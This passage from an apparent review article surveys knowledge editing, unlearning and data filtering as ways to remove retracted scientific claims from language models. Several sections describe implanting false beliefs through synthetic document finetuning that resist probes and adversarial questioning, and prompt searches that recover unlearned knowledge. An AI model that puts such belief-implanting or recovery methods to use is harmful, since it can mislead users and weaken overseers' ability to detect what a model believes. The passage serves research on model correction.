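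Editing one fact should also change related facts. Roi Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects and built a test for them, RippleEdits. Their paper, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), reports that the main editing methods often failed to update related facts, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Another test, MQuAKE, asks questions that take two to four steps of reasoning from edited facts. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance generally falls as the number of steps increases.

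Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found the same weakness when they corrected models' actual mistakes. In one example, they changed OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, so the answer to "Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born?" should change from Russia to Poland. On questions like this, most methods left the models less accurate than before the edit. Of the seven methods, only putting the correct fact in the prompt improved accuracy, and only slightly.

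In these tests, a database determines the right answer to each related question. A retraction comes with no such database, so for drug X someone has to decide whether other trials still give the dose advice enough support. Giving the model reasons as well as answers may help. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which draws on the AGM theory of belief revision, found that adding a rationale to medical edits improved results by up to 11.3%.

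Related answers may stay the same after an edit partly because the old fact is still in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether ROME and MEMIT edits to different facts all depend on the same small set of weights. For each model and method, they trained a single mask to restore the original answers to 3,000 edited facts by setting some of the edited weights to zero. The masks zeroed 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights. On edits not used in training, the models preferred the original answer at most 7.2% of the time before masking and 68% to 82% of the time afterward.

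The same mask worked for many unrelated facts, so it can't have supplied the old answers itself. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit adds a strong signal that later layers attend to too strongly, which suppresses the original fact without erasing it. They didn't test AlphaEdit, but if the claim that drug X is beneficial survives in the same way, a question that doesn't trigger the signal could still elicit it.

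### Stricter tests

Most of the high scores for knowledge editing come from easy tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how these tests usually work. The test question often repeats the exact wording of the edit. The model is given each correct token before it predicts the next one, so an early mistake can't lead to others. The test also cuts off the model's answer at the length of the correct one.

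Yang and colleagues instead let the models write complete answers and had another model judge them. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual procedure would have marked both correct because it checks only the first few words.

The test questions were ones that the models had originally answered wrongly. On the stricter test, the average success rate of six methods on Llama 2 was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Two of the methods, which add extra components to the model, lowered the average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. In some of the failures, like the repeated name, the model had learned the answer but didn't stop writing after it, which a user would still notice.

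The results were far worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT then answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5% across three models. MEMIT did better with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method tested with larger batches reached 30%.

### Thousands of edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT lost facts slowly at first and then suddenly. AlphaEdit delays this breakdown. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer on CounterFact.

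| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models did about as well as chance. Such similar scores from four different models are suspicious, and something may have gone wrong with that test. GPT-J's near-complete recovery is also hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether it is real. But other results also show damage. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and the model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones after about 5,000.

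AlphaEdit succeeded on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are designed differently. Even models that scored well often produced incoherent text after editing. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the method or a bug in its published code was responsible.

Newer methods keep working after more edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also found that AlphaEdit's performance dropped after many edits. The paper's own method preserved Llama 3 8B's abilities better over 10,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) changes different layers for different facts and reports strong performance after 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines lifelong normalization, a technique with which early edits can make later ones more stable, and reports that performance collapsed immediately without it.

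These are mostly the developers' own results, from tests on fairly small models with simple facts. Retraction Watch's database contains more than 64,000 retractions, so one edit per paper would exceed the number of edits in any of these tests, and many papers make several claims that other facts depend on. A model developer could start with the few hundred most influential retracted papers, which is within the range AlphaEdit handles well on the easier measures.

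### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning takes a less surgical approach, since it teaches the model a claim through thousands of generated texts. Slocum and colleagues compared it with AlphaEdit and with prompting by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts. The facts were of four kinds:

- events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
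- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- technical claims that sound plausible, such as the one about Roman concrete
- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into short, separate edits. For document finetuning, they turned the description into 40,000 documents and added ordinary web pages.

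They then measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim when a question doesn't mention it. For example, a model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven and describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. Prompting and document finetuning usually led the model to use the false claims in such tasks, though less so for the most obviously false ones. AlphaEdit generally didn't, and often got only one detail or consequence of a claim into the model.

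The second part is robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false claim, and AlphaEdit's changes also failed. Models trained on documents usually kept to the claim and sometimes defended it with details from the invented world.

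Longer reasoning didn't help much either. When Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, it switched between the false claim and the true one in at most about 10% of its reasoning. In one case it wrote that people commonly advise baking cakes at 350°F and still chose 450°F. Implanting false claims worked as well in larger models as in smaller ones, or better.

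The third part is internal representation, or whether the model's activity when it processes the claim resembles its activity for true statements. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to use this activity to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. When prompting or document finetuning had implanted a claim, the probe usually classified it as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

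Detecting a difference doesn't prove that the model represents the claim as false, because the generated documents have a recognisable style. For instance, they use words that express surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The results for events after the cutoff are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the unedited model already treated many of those false versions as plausible.

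Document finetuning was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

AlphaEdit's poor results partly reflect a task it wasn't designed for. One of the false claims was that Kansas voters passed an abortion amendment in 2022 by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. If an edit contains only "the amendment passed", the model can't connect it to the rest of the story, but a longer sentence mixes other information into the key. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. Medical findings pose the same problem, since a claim about drug X may apply only to a certain dose and to patients on ventilators.

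A newer method trains a model to treat a list of facts in its prompt as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents that matched whatever facts the prompt listed. This worked better than ordinary prompting, and an editor could update the list without further training. But when a user kept disagreeing over several turns, the model gave up the listed facts more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

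### Would true corrections be easier?

Researchers often test editing with false facts because a model that gives the inserted false answer must have got it from the edit. Whether the results apply to replacing a falsehood with the truth depends on what the model has already learned.

A true correction should have some advantages over an invented claim. It fits with the rest of what the model has learned about the subject, and the training data may already contain articles that support it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave a false claim was a good predictor of how well document finetuning would implant it (r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures). If the correct answer starts out more probable than an invented one, it should be easier to implant.

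But that probability depends on the training text, not on whether the claim is true. A model trained on hundreds of papers that repeat a discredited claim may assign the correction as low a probability as an ordinarily trained model assigns a false claim. A little-known retracted trial probably resembles the obscure events in the experiments, such as a golfer's decision. A famous myth appears in far more text, though far fewer other facts depend on a single reoffending rate than on the law of gravity.

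Direct evidence on true corrections comes mostly from short factual answers, and it is discouraging. Huang and colleagues collected questions that models had answered wrongly and used editing to insert the right answers. A fine-tuning method that scored nearly 100% on older tests corrected only around 60% of the errors in two of the three models, and MEMIT's performance dropped similarly. One reason for the drop is that the models could already answer many of the questions on the older tests. Llama 2 got 37% to 61% of them right before any editing. The two methods that corrected the most errors left the original weights unchanged, but one often failed on reworded questions, and with the other, the model dropped the correction more easily when a user objected.

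Yang and colleagues also replaced wrong answers with right ones and got the low scores described earlier. In both studies, though, many errors were probably guesses about obscure facts, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Correcting a guess is different from correcting a claim the model has learned from years of citations, and neither study tested claims from retracted papers.

Document finetuning is better suited to a retraction than direct editing because a document can include information that doesn't fit into a subject, a relation and an object. For example, it can include the facts that a journal retracted the trial of drug X, that nobody knows whether the drug lowers mortality, and that the dose advice needs another source. Slocum and colleagues' models learned claims even from documents labelled as false, so the new documents would have to avoid repeating the old finding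 as if it were true.

Generating 40,000 documents for one claim cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 with one model and would have cost about $16 with a cheaper one. At those prices, documents for 64,000 retractions would cost between $1 million and $5 million. Training on them would be a much larger job, because at 20 million tokens per claim they would total about 1.3 trillion tokens, not counting the ordinary web pages mixed in. Fewer documents would probably be enough for many claims. But Slocum and colleagues implanted at most 40 facts in one model, so their experiments don't show whether thousands of corrections would interfere with one another.

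## Can unlearning remove a withdrawn claim?

Unlearning only tries to remove information, so unlike knowledge editing, it doesn't need a replacement answer. Researchers developed it mainly to delete private data, copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge from models. When they tried it on claims from retracted papers, the models usually got worse at answering the questions used in training but could still answer differently worded questions about the same claims.

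### Retraining without the paper

The surest way to remove a paper's influence from a model is to delete the paper from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. *Exact unlearning* means getting the same result as this retraining. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data rarely give identical weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing models with the same probability distribution as models trained without the deleted data.

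Their method, SISA, reduces the computation needed for retraining. A developer splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. To delete a text, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy before adding each slice. Retraining can start from the last copy saved before the model was trained on the text.

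With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deletion from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, it was 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points, but this wouldn't help with a claim learned in pretraining, because the starting model would already contain it.

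Sharding also helps little when many texts repeat a claim. If 100 texts repeat a retracted finding and are randomly split across 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The developer would probably have to retrain all 20 models.

Even a model perfectly retrained without a withdrawn paper may keep repeating the paper's claim. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular texts, and reserves "unlearning" for removing a concept wherever it appears in the training data. If hundreds of articles repeat a paper's finding, a model trained without the paper will still learn it from them. Untraining the paper might then require no change to the model.

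Neither goal quite fits a retraction. Untraining comes close in principle, since it removes one source and leaves the claim in place if other texts support it, but many of those texts are news stories and reviews that relied on the retracted paper. Removing every text about the finding would remove too much, including independent studies and the retraction notice. Ideally, a developer would remove the paper and only the texts that depend on it, but for most claims there is no list of those texts.

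### Approximate unlearning

Because retraining costs so much, most research is on *approximate unlearning*, which starts from the trained model and tries to get close to the retrained one. The *forget set* contains the examples to erase, and the *retain set* contains examples to preserve. If p_θ(a | q) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer a to question q, the usual goal is to minimise

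(average of log p_θ(a | q) over the forget set) − λ × (average of log p_θ(a | q) over the retain set)

The first term falls as the answers in the forget set become less likely. Subtracting the second rewards the model for keeping the answers in the retain set likely, and λ sets the weight of this reward.

*Gradient difference* pursues both aims at once. Each training step changes the weights to

θ′ = θ + η w_f ∇L_forget − η w_r ∇L_retain

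L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary losses on the two sets, and ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. η sets the step size, while w_f and w_r set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient, so the plus sign reverses training on the forget set, which is called gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the loss as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, so the method keeps pushing down answers that the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon reduced a model to gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

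L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = p_θ(a | q) / p₀(a | q)

Here p₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning, so r starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The developer chooses the positive constant β. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This multiplier starts at 1. With β at 0.3, it drops to about 0.4 when the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was before unlearning, and to 0.03 when it is a millionth as likely.

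Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Earlier methods had difficulty making a model forget 10% of the material, whereas versions of NPO could make it forget half with reasonable results. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO.

### Ninety-one retracted papers

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested these methods on real retractions. Part of its benchmark, SciUnlearn, covers 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, the training dataset of the OLMo models. OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each. Some were multiple-choice, true-or-false or fill-in-the-blank, and others asked whether a given reason explains a given fact.

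The researchers kept the questions that OLMo could answer and split them into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. A model that has unlearned a claim from one set should also fail the questions about it in the other. To check for damage, the researchers asked about claims from papers that the retracted papers cited, and gave the models MMLU, a general knowledge test.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right before and after unlearning. NPO here includes a retain term.

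| Model and method | Set used for unlearning | Accuracy on that set | Accuracy on the other set | Accuracy on cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, NPO | 1 | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 87.3 → 68.8 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
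| OLMo 3 7B, NPO | 2 | 84.6 → 83.1 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 87.2 | 58.8 → 58.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 2 | 76.2 → 59.2 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 83.7 → 87.0 | 64.8 → 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 2 | 76.2 → 1.8 | 84.6 → 44.4 | 83.7 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

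In the first row, OLMo's accuracy fell by about 43 points on the set used for unlearning but by only six on the other set. Likewise, the loss on the correct answers rose more on the first set (3.53) than on the second (0.15).

Forgetting did carry over in some runs, but those runs also damaged other knowledge. When the researchers used the second set for unlearning, OLMo lost 33 points on the first set and 19 on the cited papers, which it was supposed to remember. NPO made Llama forget both sets, but Llama's MMLU score fell by about 14 points in one run and eight in the other. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the larger drop, from 64.8% to 51.1%, removed about a third of Llama's margin above guessing.

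Llama's lowest scores, 1.8% and 12.8% on the second set, are also too low for forgetting alone to explain. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so a model that knew nothing about the claims should get roughly a third right by guessing. Llama must either have stopped answering in the required form or learned to avoid the correct answers.

On a true-or-false question, avoiding the correct answer means giving the opposite one. Paul and colleagues give examples from another part of SciUnlearn, on computer science papers. OLMo correctly labeled a statement about software for ranking job skills as true before unlearning, but as false after unlearning with any of five methods. A retraction wouldn't justify labeling the statement false. The method is supposed to perform a contraction, but the result looks like a revision to the negation.

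The true-or-false questions may also exaggerate how little forgetting carries over from one set to the other. After gradient difference on the first computer science set, OLMo got 68 of 101 true-or-false questions wrong in that set and none of 101 in the other. In the published examples, each claim has one true statement and one false one. If most of the true statements were in the first set and most of the false ones in the second, a model that had only learned to say "false" more often would produce this pattern. Without the true-or-false questions, OLMo's error rates were 36% in the first set and 14% in the other, a smaller but still substantial gap.

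### Memory, inference and popular papers

A model can sometimes answer a question about a paper that was not in its training data. For example, one SciUnlearn question is about what happens to software that ranks skills in several languages when its developers train it further on English job titles only. Anyone who knows a little about machine learning could guess that it improves in English and gets worse in other languages, so even exact unlearning of the paper might leave the model's answer unchanged.

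Paul and colleagues give two reasons to think that OLMo was answering mostly from memory. Its average loss was 0.24 on the benchmark's questions but 3.88 on questions from papers published in 2025, after Dolma was compiled. That gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had selected benchmark questions that OLMo could answer. They also put the options for ten multiple-choice questions in every possible order, and OLMo chose correctly in 227 of 240 cases before unlearning and 114 afterwards. This rules out the possibility that OLMo was just picking a certain position, but a model that worked out the answers would also do well in any order.

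A better test might use claims that are hard to infer, such as an unexpected drug effect, or measure inference separately. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) takes the second approach in computer science. It suppresses a model's memory of an algorithm, then tests whether the model can work out the algorithm again from hints.

A paper's citation count also seemed to matter. In the computer science part of SciUnlearn, papers whose claims the model forgot in both sets tended to have fewer citations than those whose claims it forgot only in the set used for unlearning. A model has probably learned a highly cited finding from many texts in many wordings, so suppressing a few of them has less effect. Unlearning may therefore work worst on the most cited retracted papers.

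The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers changed the models in the retraction tests. According to the text, they trained all the weights, but according to the caption on the results, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller number of added ones. The choice of method can affect how much a model forgets. On the second computer science set, gradient difference lowered OLMo's accuracy from 89.2% to 53.9% with full training but only to 83.6% with LoRA. Even with full training, the forgetting didn't carry over to the other set, where accuracy fell by only about two points whichever set the researchers trained the model to forget.

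Both models are also small, and larger ones might behave differently.

### Does forgotten knowledge come back?

Other studies find that models keep much of what they appear to have forgotten. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make the model unlearn one novel. The less the fan fiction's sentences resembled the novel's, the less the model tended to forget the fan fiction, according to a standard measure of forgetting. Articles that paraphrase a retracted study are related to it much as fan fiction is to a novel.

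Jia and colleagues generated sentences that a model could learn from the forgotten text but that looked very different from it. They compared seven measures of forgetting across three models, three kinds of text and two unlearning methods. In 61.1% of the combinations, the measure gave clearly different results for the original text and the related sentences, usually showing less forgetting for the related sentences. They designed the sentences to expose failures, so the rate for ordinary related text may be lower.

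Indirect questions can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with any of five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, generally revealed more when questions took several steps of reasoning than when they were simple. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used automated searches for revealing prompts to recover up to 60% of the forgotten answers on TOFU and up to 93% on a multiple-choice benchmark.

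Further training can also bring back unlearned material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten material and compared them with a model that had never been trained on it, since any model would learn something from the fine-tuning. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the material quickly. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as full retraining. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tests unlearning of misinformation in models that handle both images and text, and measures the results after further training in which the models relearn facts. After that training, a 7-billion-parameter model unlearned with any of five methods scored at most about two points lower on classification questions about the forgotten material than a version that had skipped unlearning. With one method, however, its written answers still scored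 much lower.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can restore text it had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on sentences with the same structure as the unlearned ones restored unlearned words, even when the new sentences didn't contain the unlearned facts. Sentences on the same topic had less effect. Developers routinely fine-tune their models, so they could undo earlier unlearning without noticing.

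Journals issue retractions continually, so a developer would also have to unlearn new claims without reviving old ones. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from very small models and then removed two unrelated concepts. In one model, the loss on the fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when they removed it, then fell to 4.85 after the later removals. A loss of 4.85 corresponds to a probability below 1%, so the model still wouldn't normally have given the answer. But keeping up with retractions would require far more than two later removals.

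Newer methods suppress answers more thoroughly. On one TOFU test, a judge model gave *BLADE* (2026) a leakage score of 0.01, compared with 1.23 for NPO and 1.50 for gradient difference. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material still weakened the suppression. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, try to suppress the link between a question's context and a fact rather than whole answers, which is closer to what a retracted claim requires.

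Training a model to pass a test for internal traces of a claim doesn't ensure that the claim is gone. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 published models unlearned with eight methods. The stronger the traces of the knowledge a model was meant to forget, the more of that knowledge returned with further training. But when the researchers trained models to reduce the measured traces, the measurements improved and even more knowledge came back.

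*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable account. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it back, and classifies NPO as a method that achieves this. When the researchers examined the internal activity of unlearned models, the removed answers looked no different from facts the models had never learned. They acknowledge that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Their result is hard to reconcile with the answers that Rybak and colleagues recovered through prompts alone, though a longer search for prompts may explain part of the difference.

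The right standard for unlearning depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to keep dangerous knowledge from a determined attacker must guard against elaborate prompts and deliberate retraining. Hardly anyone will attack a model to extract a retracted finding about vitamin supplements. The more important test for such a claim is whether the model repeats it when an ordinary user rewords the question, and the models in SciUnlearn often failed this much easier test.

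### What the model says instead

After unlearning a false claim, a model may give another wrong answer instead of the correct one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 passages containing false claims about 50 famous people, such as the claim that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They then applied unlearning methods to the passages and checked whether the model's original answers returned.

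In one version of the experiment, the false passages lowered the model's accuracy from 65.8% to 45.7%. NPO raised it to 63.4%, but gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. Of the facts the model knew before the false passages but got wrong afterward, NPO restored 73.4%. Gradient ascent restored 21.3% and led to new wrong answers on 66.3%.

The NPO result is encouraging because the researchers gave the method no correct information. The true facts must have remained in the model after it learned the false ones, as the original facts did in Holmov and colleagues' experiments on editing. But the conditions were favourable, because the model had learned the true facts first, and the training on false facts and the unlearning both changed the same small set of added weights.

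For a retracted finding, the model often has no earlier answer to restore. If a fraudulent trial was the first to test a drug, the model never learned a correct result. NPO did worst on facts that Llama had known poorly to begin with, such as people's causes of death. It also failed when the false information was less orderly. Rezaei and colleagues inserted the names of five of the famous people into unrelated articles. This lowered accuracy on questions about those people from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.4%.

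### Is forgetting the right goal?

People who ask a model about a retracted finding have often already heard it elsewhere. If the model has unlearned the study, it can't alert them to the retraction and can only guess or reply that it has no information. Researchers who ask a model to check a reference list have the same problem. The models Thelwall tested already missed most famous retractions, and unlearning the papers would probably make them miss the rest.

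Unlearning should remove a model's belief that drug X lowers mortality but keep its knowledge that a trial reported this and that a journal retracted the paper. The claim and its history are described in nearly the same words, so training against the claim may also suppress the history. Similarly, a model that had forgotten *Roe v. Wade* couldn't explain what the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

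Developers could put statements about the retraction in the retain set, so that the model retains them while it unlearns the finding. SciUnlearn's retain sets contain claims from cited papers and background details from the retracted papers, so its results don't show whether this would work. Zhang and colleagues also describe a loss that trains a model to give a chosen harmless answer, such as "I don't know", to questions in the forget set. Developers could instead choose an answer that says the study was withdrawn, although this would be closer to correcting the model than to making it forget.

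Another approach does not change the model's weights. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's draft answer against a list of material it should not reveal, and rewrites the answer if it finds a match. The system is designed to hide information, but a similar one with a list of retractions could add a warning.

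A model that had really unlearned a retracted finding wouldn't bring it up by itself, though it might still accept the claim if a user stated it. By contrast, a model that can identify the finding as retracted might still use it when drafting a treatment summary, because Chen and colleagues' tests showed that models often let errors pass in routine tasks even when they can recognise them.

Deletion is also a sensible goal when the problem is the data itself. If a journal retracts a paper because the paper disclosed patients' details without their consent, the patients gain little from a model that repeats the details and then mentions the retraction. They can reasonably ask for the details to be removed, whether or not the paper's conclusions were true.

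## Can cleaner or corrective training data fix it?

Knowledge editing and unlearning are meant to repair a model that has already learned a discredited claim. Developers can also change the training data, either by filtering out retracted papers or by adding texts that state the correction. Filtering works best when few other texts repeat the claim. Corrective training often fixes a model's direct answer about the claim, but the model may still make mistakes on questions that depend on that answer.

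### Finding retracted papers in a dataset

A developer who wants to remove retracted papers can start with a list such as Retraction Watch's database and look for each paper in the training data. The most reliable way is to match DOIs, the permanent identifiers publishers give articles. Memon and colleagues matched DOIs first, then compared the titles of the remaining papers, allowing for small differences. Some records drop out in the process. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) started with 49,721 retraction records and kept 39,449 after removing duplicates and records without a DOI and matching the rest to a database of papers.

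Matching by title can also remove too much. A search for the retracted Long COVID trial would probably find the corrected version that replaced it the same day. It might also find the retraction notice, since notices usually repeat the paper's title.

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma dataset. peS2o contained about 12,229 of the 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, or nearly one in three. In a sample of 145 of these papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the dataset. The AI model Claude made these judgments and no person reviewed them, so the figures are approximate.

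No major AI developer seems to have reported removing or labelling retracted papers. Several say they filter out harmful content, but none gives precise details, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Developers of scientific models have described other filters. The training data for *Galactica* (2022), which included 48 million papers and abstracts, left out journals with a low impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. That filter would not exclude retracted papers in highly cited journals such as *The Lancet*.

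The pipeline in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) uses a language model to score each paper's quality from 1 to 10 and discards papers that score below 8. Many retracted papers might pass this filter, since GPT-4o mini gave high grades to most of the famous retracted papers in Thelwall and colleagues' test. The pipeline also removes errata, so it can keep a flawed paper and discard its correction.

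The Research Information opinion piece *Why scholarly publishing needs a neutral governance body for the AI age* proposes a standard for training data that would include exclusion lists for retracted papers. Such lists would need to cover more than the publisher's copy because, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, researchers leave copies of their papers on many other sites. In the same article, Caitlin Bakker of the University of Regina points out that publishers mark retractions in very different ways.

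### What filtering can remove

O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence of what filtering can achieve, although they were trying to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list terms typical of such material and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. For the main stage of training, they removed all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the total. For a later stage, they also tried a less strict version in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

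They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On the harder of two tests of the dangerous material, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. They did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training. The filtered models also held up well against fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the dangerous material, whereas models made to unlearn something after training often recover it with far less fine-tuning.

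A retracted finding is harder to filter out than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues could accept losing some harmless biology along with the dangerous material. But a filter for a false finding about drug X, like unlearning, may also remove the sound trials and the retraction notice, because they use much the same words as the false claim.

How well filtering works also depends on how many sources repeat a claim. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents. A rarely cited finding may fit that description, but the claim that vaccines cause autism does not. Removing Wakefield's paper would leave decades of news stories, campaign material and social media posts, as well as the current CDC page.

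Lesser-known retracted papers are also cited elsewhere. The Wikipedia pages that Shi and colleagues studied cited 833 different retracted papers. Gracia found that other works had cited 53% of a random sample of retracted papers a year or more after retraction. Of 24 such citations that Gracia's AI reader could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

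Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents loses less good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both methods on medical text and found that removing tokens suppressed medical ability as well as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match unfiltered models in medicine. A developer could use the same method to cut one sentence about a retracted trial from a review and keep the rest. But their classifiers only had to recognise medical text, which is much easier than working out which medical statements depend on a particular trial.

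### Labels and replacements

Gracia proposes attaching the retraction notice or official correction to each document as metadata, so that people who build datasets can drop, replace or flag the text. Replacement suits errors in legislation because an official corrected version exists. In a dataset of European Union laws, Gracia found that 1,989 of 2,082 errors the EU had corrected (95.5%) were still there. The French version of a directive on drivers' working hours, for example, said employers must keep records for at least one year instead of two.

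Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind. Of the answers that committed to one version of the law, 45% gave the erroneous one. When shown the erroneous and corrected wording together, the models picked the corrected text only 53% of the time, little better than chance. When Gracia added dates and labelled one version as the official correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

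Those labels were in the prompt, where a model can use them as evidence. Labels in training data may be much less effective, since Slocum and colleagues found that models absorbed plausible claims even from documents that began with a warning that the content was false.

### Pairing falsehoods with corrections

Developers can train a model to respond to a false claim with the correction, instead of training it to predict a false document with a warning attached. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) call this immunization in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, paired each with a correction, and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

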